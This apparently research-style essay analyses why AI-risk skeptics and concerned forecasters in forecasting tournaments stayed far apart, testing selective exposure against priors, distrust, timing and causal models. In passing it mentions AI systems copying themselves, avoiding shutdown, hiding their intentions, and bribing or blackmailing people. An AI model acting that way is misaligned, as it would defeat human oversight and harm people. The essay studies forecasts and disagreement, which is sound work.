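For one of the 2023 questions, participants forecast whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematics problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this 10% and the median skeptic 20%. In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The 2023 question resolves positively only if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy finds that someone identified the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system.

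Both camps expected the answer to make little difference to their estimates. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no, and the median skeptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. Asking the same people again after a yes would test these forecasts. If the skeptics' estimates rose well above 0.12%, the 2023 forecasts of what would change their minds would deserve less trust, and the case that missing information matters would be stronger.

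Two other questions are leaning toward "no." Companies have spent far more on AI, whereas a cut in investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured the skeptics. Researchers have not agreed on a solution to the alignment problem, though such an agreement would have reassured the concerned camp.

Regulation is harder to judge. Every concerned participant would have become less worried if the US government had adopted at least four of twelve policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, but the median skeptic's level of concern would not have changed. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of a model on safety grounds by 2030.

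Another of the 2023 questions was whether AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters, and the answer is in dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the institute's summary of a February survey on the subject left out important nuance, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer.

The METR question will resolve by the end of 2030. METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete do not answer it, because a system might complete long tasks and still be unable to copy itself or avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at about 23% if nobody finds the three abilities by then, and the median skeptic expected to put it at 0.1%.

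## How selective exposure could still be the cause

Participants in the 2023 study expected even the best near-term evidence to close little of the gap between them. Selective exposure could still have caused that gap. Years of one-sided reading and conversation may have taught people whom to believe, how to interpret new findings and which objections to raise against them, and a few weeks of shared reading might not change those habits.

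Anyone who defends selective exposure this way has to show that one-sided exposure produced a lasting habit of judgement, and that this habit then kept the other side's material from having its full effect. The tournaments provide some evidence about the second step but almost none about the first, because participants arrived with their habits already formed.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, which people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people miss relevant voices because their sources happen to leave those voices out. Nguyen imagines someone whose social network is made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, and who hears all about new developments in opera and ballet but might not notice their country sliding into fascism. Exposure can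 end this kind of bubble, because the professors have not misled anyone and the person has no reason to distrust an outsider who brings the news.

In an echo chamber, people hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that trusts its members far more than outsiders, and whose members must accept some core beliefs, including reasons for that distrust. His main example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners a reason to dismiss contrary reports before they heard them. Exposure may even strengthen an echo chamber, because each hostile report seems to confirm the host's warnings.

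The model of two forecasters who pool their evidence describes a bubble. The camps' failure to converge is therefore good evidence that they were not simply in bubbles, but much weaker evidence against echo chambers.

There were some signs of an echo chamber in 2023. Blake, the skeptic who complained of the concerned camp's silos, also dismissed its "doom-loop scenarios" and compared its fears to those about the year-2000 computer bug. Someone who holds these views already has an explanation for the next alarming argument, and so a reason to discount it. But most members of each camp were satisfied with the other camp, which is hard to reconcile with the systematic distrust that Nguyen describes.

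Nguyen describes a milder version that fits better. Well-meaning people can build personal echo chambers on what he calls a cognitive island, a subject in which nobody can check whether a supposed expert really is one. He suggests morality and aesthetics as possible examples and does not discuss AI, but forecasts about 2100 have the same problem. People who cannot check experts' records have to judge experts by whether their thinking seems sound, and will tend to choose those who already think as they do.

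### How people learn whom to trust

Distrust can also grow without anyone encouraging it, according to a mathematical model in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024). People in the model want to know a series of facts, such as how well masks work or how much fraud occurred in an election, but never learn the truth. Each person thinks about each fact alone, then hears from one or more sources. She judges a source by how closely its reports match her own reasoning, which she believes is unbiased. If her reasoning leans slightly to one side, sources that lean the same way will match it slightly better, and she will trust them more.

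In the simplest version of the model, her trust in a source settles at

source's accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) ÷ accuracy of her own reasoning

Accuracy here means correlation with the truth, and bias means correlation with one side's position, which is negative if the source favours the other side. The final division can turn a small bias into a large difference in trust. Someone whose own reasoning is poor expects even a perfect source to agree with that reasoning only loosely, so she treats slightly closer agreement as a sign of much greater accuracy.

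For example, give her a small bias of 0.1 and three sources to judge. One is neutral, and the other two have biases of 0.5 in opposite directions:

| | Leans her way | Neutral | Leans the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Her trust, if her reasoning has accuracy 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Her trust, if her reasoning has accuracy 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

In the model, a person with a small bias rightly trusts the neutral source most when she reasons well. If she reasons poorly, the same bias leads her to trust the like-minded source three times as much as the opposing one, although the two are equally accurate. The model's conditions seem to apply here, because most people's unaided reasoning about AI in 2100 is probably poor and no one can check it against the outcome.

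Showing everyone more sources does not necessarily reduce disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be about as large when people follow every source as when they follow only those that share their views, and it can even be larger. For example, if there are three sources and people with very small biases can follow only one, they may all choose the neutral one and agree. If they follow all three, each person combines them in a way that suits their own bias, and they disagree.

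This result undermines the premise that common exposure closes gaps, but it does not show that selective exposure caused the gap between the camps. The people in the model start with biased reasoning, and the economists don't settle where that bias comes from. They mention motivated reasoning, selective memory, and surroundings that bring some examples to mind more easily. Early one-sided reading could create such a bias, but so could temperament. The model also produces lasting disagreement among people who have always seen every source, which shows that such disagreement doesn't require selective exposure.

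Unlike the people in the model, superforecasters have seen how hundreds of questions turned out, so they have had a chance to learn which sources to trust. That should have corrected some of their biases about short-run events, but it may have done little for their views on the distant future.

### What an 8% discount would look like

It is easy to add distrust to the pooling model. Suppose each forecaster gives the other's evidence only a fraction w of the weight she gives her own. As before, L is their shared starting log-odds, a is the weight of her evidence for catastrophe and b is the weight of his evidence against it. After they share everything, their log-odds are:

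- hers: L + a − w × b
- his: L − b + w × a

The gap between them is now (1 − w) × (a + b), so it has shrunk by the fraction w. The gap between the medians in 2023 shrank by 8% in log-odds, which gives w = 0.08. If the two bodies of evidence were equally strong, forecasts of 25% and 0.10% would become 21% and 0.13%. The actual final medians were 20% and 0.12%.

At that discount, evidence that should have a likelihood ratio of 10 counts as 10^0.08, or about 1.2. Ordinary doubt about whether a speaker is careful can produce a discount this large, without contempt for the other side. Suppose a careful researcher would certainly make a particular argument if catastrophe were coming and would have a 10% chance of making it otherwise, while a partisan would make it in either case. A skeptic who thinks the speaker has a 19% chance of being careful and an 81% chance of being partisan should assign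 the argument a likelihood ratio of 1/(0.19 × 0.1 + 0.81), which is also about 1.2.

The close match is weak evidence of distrust, because some value of w will always reproduce the narrowing. The 8% may also be too high. Without the one influential revision that a participant attributed to outside events, it would be 3%, and evidence with a ratio of 10 would have counted as if its ratio were only 1.07. If selective exposure had created just 8% of the gap, a fully trusting exchange would have produced the same narrowing. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure trust separately from the change in forecasts.

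Researchers could test for distrust between the camps by showing participants the same unfamiliar argument and attributing it at random to a superforecaster or an AI safety researcher. If skeptics changed their forecasts much more when they thought a superforecaster had written it, distrust would be part of why the camps still disagree.

### Whose change of mind would count

The 2023 study included a rougher measure of trust. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The table shows how much each question was worth to the median participant, as a percentage of an oracle's value:

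| By 2030 | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |

These values are small, as they were for every question, but skeptics would respond more to superforecasters' concern than to alignment researchers'. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters became that worried. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their forecast at all. One of them, Gus, explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

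Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would treat a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign of surprising new information, and doubt that participants simply meant to follow their friends. They also conclude that the camps largely do not trust each other's analyses.

A piece of news can drive the camps further apart. Riley, who was concerned, put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion. Riley would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they did not, while Claire's estimate would not change either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not become less worried, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 points to about 33.

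However, the two questions in the table differ in direction, since one is about superforecasters becoming more worried and the other is about alignment researchers becoming less worried. A skeptic at 0.1% has almost no room to go lower, and would learn little from hearing that other people had moved towards her view. A question about alignment researchers becoming more worried would better test the skeptics' trust in them, but the study didn't include one.

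There can also be good reasons to find one's peers informative. Nguyen describes someone who believes in the Paleo diet, trusts people because they believe in it too, and then treats their agreement as confirmation. Their agreement is weak evidence, because he selected them for it. Similarly, AI safety researchers' worry is weaker evidence than it looks, since many chose the field because they were worried. But if they stopped worrying, that would be strong evidence, because nobody selected them for it. Superforecasters have earned some trust through their forecasting records. We would therefore expect people to prefer their own peers after years of one-sided exposure, but also if they had thought sensibly about whom to believe.

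### The same evidence, read differently

Economists usually assume that people start with fairly similar beliefs, reasoning that enough common experience will remove their disagreements. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, questioned that argument, which closely resembles the premise that common exposure should bring the camps together.

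Earlier theorems had established that Bayesians who see the same endless stream of evidence will come to agree, provided they know how probable each piece of evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016) proved that even slight uncertainty about those probabilities can leave a large disagreement that no amount of further evidence removes.

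In an invented example, two forecasters both put the risk of catastrophe at 1.8% and watch thousands of safety tests on AI systems. Each is almost certain that the systems will misbehave in 8% of tests if catastrophe is coming and in 2% if it is not. The actual rate is 5%, which both had considered nearly impossible. Each must now judge whether it is more likely that dangerous systems misbehaved less than expected or that safe systems misbehaved more. If one forecaster thinks the result is 18 times more probable with catastrophe coming than without, and the other thinks it is 18 times less probable, their estimates of the risk become 25% and 0.1%. More tests would not settle the disagreement, because they would only confirm the 5% rate, which both already accept.

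Selective exposure could still explain the lack of convergence if past reading shaped how forecasters interpret surprising results. Someone who has read for years about AI systems that hide their intentions may see a low rate of misbehaviour as a sign of concealment, while someone who has read mostly about technologies that disappointed their promoters may see a high rate as a sign that the systems don't work very well.

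If each camp had learned its own way of reading evidence, its members would interpret events similarly. The 2023 results are mixed. Everyone in the concerned camp would have become less worried if any one of seven events had occurred, including a solution to the alignment problem, and more worried if either of two others had. The skeptics were more divided. This pattern is consistent with members of the concerned camp having read the same literature.

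On other questions, people disagreed just as much within a camp as between camps. Very fast economic growth, for example, would make six of the concerned participants less worried and five more worried. Among the skeptics, two would be less worried and five more worried. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people, one concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 6% and another at 90%. The camps also sometimes agreed, and nearly everyone thought it would be a bad sign if the computing power needed for a leading result fell a hundredfold within a month.

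So participants were unsure how to read many kinds of evidence, but their camp often predicted poorly how they would read it. Acemoglu and colleagues also identify conditions under which a little uncertainty has little effect on whether people eventually agree, so their theorem shows that permanent disagreement is possible, not that it should be expected. Everyone in the theorem sees the same evidence throughout, so the theorem describes how a disagreement can last but doesn't suggest that one-sided exposure caused it.

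An experiment with newcomers could test whether past exposure shapes how people interpret new evidence. Researchers would randomly assign the newcomers to spend several weeks reading background material from one camp or the other, then show everyone the same new findings. If the two groups assigned different likelihood ratios to those findings, the earlier reading would have caused the difference.

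### Looking for support during the tournament

Participants in the XPT may also have kept selecting what they saw. With millions of words on the platform, everyone had to choose what to read and how carefully. Karger and colleagues consider the lack of persuasion puzzling if participants were methodically sifting the evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded".

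A forecaster who ignores unwelcome evidence about next year may soon be publicly wrong, so she has a reason to look for it. She faces no such penalty on a question about 2100. If this explanation is right, the two sides had access to the same material but took in different parts of it, so the tournament never created the common exposure that the argument requires.

Karger and colleagues report that the participants who were most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk, even though accurate predictions earned them money. They also report that these participants' own long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range forecasts were not.

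Both patterns have other explanations. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to begin only when AI systems surpass humans, so they would make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the century even if they had read everything fairly. The overestimate may come from having worried friends and colleagues rather than from what people read during the tournament. Both patterns also concern only the most worried participants, so they do not explain why the superforecasters failed to move towards the experts.

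The one-to-one calls in the 2023 study left less room for selective reading than the XPT did. Yet the study's medians converged by only 8% in log-odds, compared with 18% in the XPT. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but if selective reading had been the main obstacle in the XPT, we would expect more convergence in 2023.

Records of which comments each participant opened, and for how long, would provide much more direct evidence. If participants read both sides on questions that would resolve soon but mostly their own side on questions about 2100, that would be strong evidence that selective exposure caused the lack of convergence.

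### Harder scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

People can also read the same studies and still end up with different evidence. The philosopher Thomas Kelly made this point in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), partly in response to Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on capital punishment. People usually examine a study that contradicts their view more closely than one they agree with, rather than ignoring it, and so find more flaws in it and more alternative explanations for its results. Those flaws and explanations become part of their evidence, so two people with opposing views each have objections that the other has not worked out.

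Suppose two people start with no view on the odds of catastrophe, though she is slightly inclined to expect it and he is slightly inclined to doubt it. Both read one finding for catastrophe and one against it, each deserving a likelihood ratio of 10. Taken at face value, the findings would cancel out. But each person looks hard at the unwelcome finding and discovers a problem that reduces its ratio to 2. This multiplies her odds by 5 and divides his by 5. Their odds now differ by a factor of 25, or 3.2 in log-odds, which is more than half the initial gap between the camps in 2023.

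The effect of an early imbalance in exposure could grow until it no longer depended on what people read next. Someone who heard the case for concern first would lean toward it and then find more problems in the skeptics' arguments than in the ones she already accepted. Reading the same material would give both camps more to object to. The 2023 skeptics, who spent much of their time writing out their reasons, may have raised many such objections.

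But if the camps differed mainly because each had counterarguments the other hadn't heard, exchanging them, which was the purpose of the forum and calls, should have brought the camps together. Kelly's mechanism can still explain the disagreement only if people scrutinised the other side's objections as harshly as its original arguments. Eve and Wesley's exchange about AI systems' goals went roughly this way, with each reply producing another objection, but one exchange isn't enough to tell how common this was.

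The mechanism implies that the order of reading matters. To test this, researchers could give newcomers the same arguments for and against concern about AI, with half reading the case for concern first and the other half reading the case against it first. If the groups' views still differed months later, a temporary imbalance in exposure would have produced a lasting disagreement, even though everyone had read the same arguments.

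### Tens of hours against years

The simplest objection is that the exercises were too short. A safety researcher who has worked full time for five years has spent roughly 9,000 hours among people who take the risk seriously. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, about 0.3% of that. If beliefs depend on the total amount of material people have seen on each side, such a small addition shouldn't change them much.

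This objection is stronger for the concerned camp than for the skeptics. Few of the XPT's superforecasters had worked much on existential risk. The 80 hours that skeptics spent on the 2023 study may have been more time than many of them had ever given the subject, and their reading list favoured concern. Their skepticism could instead come from years of forecasting a world in which dramatic change was rare, but that is a different explanation from their having missed the case for worrying about AI.

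If the camps failed to converge only because they had too few hours, more hours should narrow the gap. At the 2023 rate of 8% per eight-week programme, halving the gap in log-odds would take just over eight programmes, or about 15 months. At the 3% rate that excludes the one influential revision, it would take more than three years. A study of that length would be expensive but possible.

The evidence gives little reason to expect more exposure to change minds. Even among the most active XPT participants, few changed their minds, and the median skeptic moved less after 80 hours than newcomers did after one hour at Harvard. The skeptics seem to have reached a point where further hours made little difference.

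The objection that participants had too little time was also made about the XPT. The institute designed a more intensive study partly to answer it, and the same objection is now made about that study. A still more intensive format might produce convergence, but anyone who blames a lack of time should say in advance how much would be enough.

### A hypothesis that survives any result

If the camps had converged, people who blame selective exposure for the disagreement would have taken this as proof that one-sided exposure had divided them. If they can also explain the lack of convergence by distrust, differing interpretations, selective reading, harsh scrutiny or a lack of time, then no outcome would have counted against their hypothesis, and the tournaments did not test it.

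It helps to separate two versions of the hypothesis. In the simple version, people lack the other side's material and will change their minds when they get it. In the entrenched version, years of one-sided exposure have also changed how people handle new material. Suppose someone starts out giving each version a 25% chance, with the other 50% going to explanations that do not involve exposure. As in the earlier example, she thinks little convergence has a 10% chance of occurring under the simple version and an 80% chance under the other explanations. She also gives it an 80% chance under the entrenched version:

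| | Before | Chance of little convergence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple selective exposure | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Entrenched selective exposure | 25% | 80% | 32% |
| Other explanations | 50% | 80% | 64% |

The simple version now has almost no probability. The entrenched version has become more likely, but only because the probability that the simple version lost was divided among the remaining explanations. It is still half as likely as the other explanations, as it was before. Someone who found it plausible before the tournaments can still find it plausible, but cannot claim that the lack of convergence supports it over its rivals.

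Defenders of the selective exposure explanation could make it testable by committing to predictions, as adversarial collaborators do. Someone who thinks distrust keeps the camps from converging should expect forecasters to give anonymous arguments far more weight than signed ones, and should give up that explanation if they don't. Even a successful prediction would show only what keeps the camps apart now. To find out whether one-sided exposure first divided them, researchers would have to follow people from before they joined either camp, and compare those who happened to have colleagues worried about AI risk with similar people who did not.

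## Other explanations of the persistent gap

People who had read exactly the same things all their lives could still disagree about AI risk as widely as the two camps do. They might start from different assumptions, trust different kinds of argument, or expect AI to develop at a different pace. They might also have chosen their colleagues and their reading because of what they already believed. These explanations make different predictions about what should bring the camps together:

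| Explanation | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|
| Simple selective exposure | Exchanging evidence and arguments |
| Different starting points | Very little, if both sides read new evidence the same way |
| Different standards of evidence | Demonstrations, but not arguments |
| Different expectations about timing | Assuming the same date for powerful AI, or looking further ahead |
| Different causal models | Research on how AI systems acquire goals and how people respond |
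| Different handling of tiny probabilities | Asking for the forecast in another form |
| Self-selection | Nothing that the other side can supply as reading |
| Identity and reputation | Making it less costly to change one's mind |

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread across the world. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned camp thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent.

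People who know the same history can make very different forecasts if they compare AI to different things, as an invented example shows. Laplace's rule of succession estimates that something that has happened in s of n past cases has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. A skeptic treats AI as one more technology, counts 1,000 earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and gets 1/1,002, or 0.1%. A concerned forecaster treats AI as a more intelligent species, counts ten kinds of animal that met humans, two of which died out, and gets 3/12, or 25%. Each can accept the other's count and still disagree about which list AI belongs on, because nothing on either list settles that question.

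However, a skeptic who was unsure which list to use should forecast a risk well above 0.1%. Giving the species list a weight of one in twenty would raise the forecast to about 1.3%. Wesley, from the concerned camp, wrote in the final survey that rival reference classes should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". Different starting points can therefore explain the whole gap only if most skeptics were almost certain the species comparison was wrong, or thought it implied a much lower risk.

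Aumann's theorem shows why it matters whether the camps had a common prior. The two forecasters in the earlier example both started at 1.8% and then saw opposite evidence, which moved her to 25% and him to 0.1%. If each knows where the other started and trusts the other's reasoning, they can agree without exchanging any evidence. She can work out from his forecast that his evidence divided the odds by 18, and he can work out from hers that her evidence multiplied them by 18. Both then adjust for the other's evidence and return to 1.8%.

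If two forecasters have no evidence, and 25% and 0.1% are simply where they started, neither has a reason to move when the other announces a forecast. Each learns only what the other has always assumed. They can disagree forever, even though both are honest and follow Bayes' rule.

The general proof uses averages. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them, including that her probability for some event is p and his is q. Her private information could be any of several things compatible with M, and she must give the event probability p in every case, or p would not be common knowledge. Her probability for the event given M alone is an average over those cases, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, his is q. If they share a prior, the probability of the event given M is the same for both of them, so p equals q. If their priors differ, that probability can differ between them,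 and so p and q can differ too.

The theorem is also a problem for explanations that rely on selective exposure alone. Ideal reasoners with a common prior must agree once their forecasts are common knowledge, however one-sided their past reading was. One-sided reading therefore cannot sustain a disagreement without another cause, such as distrust, different priors or ordinary human failures to follow Bayes' rule. Those failures are so common that a lasting disagreement is weak evidence of different priors.

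Priors are also difficult to use as a rival explanation to selective exposure. Priors in Aumann's sense come before any evidence, but the different priors that Rosenberg and colleagues described were views that participants brought to the study after decades of reading and experience. One-sided exposure during those years could have helped to produce a skeptic's sense that the world changes slowly.

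The XPT's experts also gave higher estimates than its superforecasters for nuclear and biological risks, which suggests that the two groups differ in outlook more generally. Starting points can change, though. In 2023, one concerned participant lowered a forecast after learning more about how early humans affected related species.

### Different standards of evidence

The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. On a call with Wesley, the skeptic Blake did not dismiss the individual points but said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Another skeptic, Gus, distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Wesley thought the central argument was not long or convoluted: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they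 don't know how to control what it would want.

Forecasters who differ moderately on each step of an argument can differ greatly on its conclusion. If catastrophe requires five steps and a forecaster gives each a 76% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall probability is 0.76⁵, or about 25%. A forecaster who gives each step 25%, about a third as much, gets an overall probability of about 0.1%, which is about 250 times lower.

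If the camps differ in this way, skeptics should change their forecasts in response to demonstrations but not arguments. The 2023 results fit that prediction fairly well. Few skeptics said an argument had lastingly raised their forecast, but the median skeptic expected a positive METR result to raise it tenfold. Superforecasters have since responded to AI's actual progress.

But the skeptics would have behaved much the same if they had already heard all the arguments. A blanket distrust of long arguments also does not explain why superforecasters accepted the first half of Carlsmith's argument more readily than he did. They seem to have judged each step individually.

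An experiment could isolate this explanation. Researchers would give skeptics a new claim about how AI systems behave, supporting it with a theoretical argument for half of them and a laboratory result for the other half. They would choose an argument and a result that concerned forecasters found equally convincing. If the laboratory result changed the skeptics' views much more than the argument did, the skeptics would have a different standard of evidence from the concerned forecasters.

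People may learn their standards of evidence at work. A superforecaster gets quick feedback on hundreds of questions for which past frequencies are a good guide. A safety researcher studies systems that nobody has built yet, and so often has only theory to go on. These experiences would have a lasting effect even if both people had heard the other side's arguments about AI.

### Different expectations about timing

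The camps agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Yet when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

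At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of severe harms. These were human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, each caused by AI or its misuse. On these questions the camps were much closer:

| Event | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 5.3 |
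| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| Any of the severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.4 |

The concerned camp expected most of the danger to come before 2100. It assigned only 3% to the following century and 1% to the eight centuries after that, while the skeptics assigned 12% and 20% to those periods. So a skeptic may be nearly as pessimistic as a concerned participant about the distant future and still give a tiny probability for this century.

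The camps may have had different harms in mind, so they may agree less than these forecasts suggest. The skeptics' median forecasts for the various routes to extinction by 2100 add up to about 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% came from lesser harms. For the concerned camp, extinction made up roughly 15 of the 35 percentage points. The later forecasts covered all the harms together, so they don't show whether the skeptics expected extinction eventually or only a long period of misery.

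Hadshar reports a more direct test of timing from a survey after the XPT. Participants assumed that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070 and then estimated the chance of human extinction. The table compares their answers with the same people's forecasts from the tournament:

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 2.2 |
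| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 0.9 |

Fixing the arrival date of AGI closed only about a sixth of the gap. Allowing another century closed much more, which suggests that the groups disagreed more about how quickly disaster might follow AGI than about when AGI would arrive. If selective exposure divided the groups, it did not do so mainly by giving them different AGI timelines.

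Only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, and the survey question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction. In the tournament, the two groups had given the same figures, 1% and 6%, for extinction from any cause by 2100, without assuming AGI. If people also counted every cause in the survey, assuming AGI may have barely changed their forecasts. The experts' answer also fell from 6% to 3% when the question assumed world economic growth of more than 15% in a year instead of AGI.

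Differences in timing therefore describe part of the disagreement but don't explain why one camp expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after AI could outthink them. In follow-up calls and written explanations, skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, and thought AI might run out of useful training data. The concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development and could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, without needing robots.

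The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned. Subtracting those figures from each camp's chance of developing it at all leaves roughly a 70% chance of powerful AI in wide use for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned. That difference is far too small to explain most of the gap, so the camps must disagree about what widely used AI would do.

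### Different causal models

The two camps disagreed about what AI systems would want. Skeptics argued that only a small fraction of possible goals would give an AI system a reason to kill everyone. Gus put the chance that an AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and said that a few other skeptics thought this was high. Blake pointed out that no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach, even though people kill the ones in their homes. The concerned participants answered that an AI system wouldn't need to be hostile to humans to kill them. It might remove them as rivals for resources, or destroy what they need to live while pursuing some other goal.

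The forecasts reflect this dispute. For extinction that AI brings about intentionally by 2100, the medians were 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the skeptics, a ratio of 600. The camps were much closer on extinction through misuse of AI, where the motive is human, with medians of 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of 17.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of the dispute in what people say publicly. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running series in which researchers and executives often discuss AI, and used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including those of guests who had never met. They identified premises that contradicted each other and set aside any contradiction that would disappear once a more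 basic one was resolved. This left the "root" disagreements:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (how one thing leads to another) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed about causes and forecasts much more often than the frequency of such premises would suggest, and about facts and values less often. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks that people will develop AI gradually and find countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that a system that keeps modifying itself cannot be made permanently safe, and that there is no second attempt after an existential failure.

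Values probably matter even less to the gap in the tournaments, because participants estimated how likely a catastrophe was, not how bad it would be. The finding about facts is compatible with selective exposure, because Koçak and colleagues counted contradictions. A guest who has never heard of a fact doesn't deny it, so evidence known to only one side would not appear in their results as a disagreement.

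The method also depends heavily on the language models' interpretation. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the extraction, but it does not show that podcast guests give their real reasons for their beliefs.

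The evidence best supports describing the camps' disagreement as a difference in causal models. However, this is a weak alternative to selective exposure because it doesn't explain where the models came from.

### Different handling of tiny probabilities

Part of the gap might come from how people turn a feeling of "very unlikely" into a number. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss and the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

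For AI, that is a drop of more than 13 in log-odds, over twice the gap between the two camps in 2023. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear from the survey which mattered more. Seeing several very rare events may lead people to conclude that extinction is one of them, and a percentage scale may make 1% feel like the lowest sensible answer.

The effect should be smaller for tournament participants. Many experts had settled on a figure before they arrived, and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. But the public's answers moved so far that a much weaker effect could still matter. A shift a tenth as large in log-odds would still change someone's odds by a factor of almost four. Nobody has tried both formats on the two camps.

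Both camps answered in percentages, so even a large effect of that format would explain the gap only if it acted on the camps differently. There are signs that it might. The skeptics' medians for three very different routes to extinction all fell between 0.01% and 0.03%, so they may have used such numbers to mean "hardly possible". Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so the camps may have given different numbers for similar levels of worry. An odds format could also widen the gap if it led skeptics to write one in a million while the concerned participants stayed near one in four.

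Small probabilities cannot fully explain the gap, because the camps also disagreed about events that neither considered extremely rare. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest skeptic forecast, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%.

A single probability can also hide how much a forecaster thinks they don't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes dividing a forecaster's view into certainty that catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), which together add up to 1. The probability is then C/(C + N). Lohn shows that two people could be equally certain of catastrophe and still give probabilities as far apart as the camps' initial medians:

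| | C | N | I | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Skeptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

In this example, the concerned forecaster sees almost no evidence either way, while the skeptic sees a good deal of evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't think the real camps were like this, because he thinks the concerned participants' argument about displaced species implies a higher C and the skeptics' argument about slow change implies a higher N. The institute could have settled this by asking people separately how strong the evidence is on each side, but it asked only for probabilities.

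### Self-selection

People may go into AI safety because they already worry about AI. They would then meet colleagues who share that worry and read papers about the dangers of AI, so an outsider would see the same pattern that selective exposure produces.

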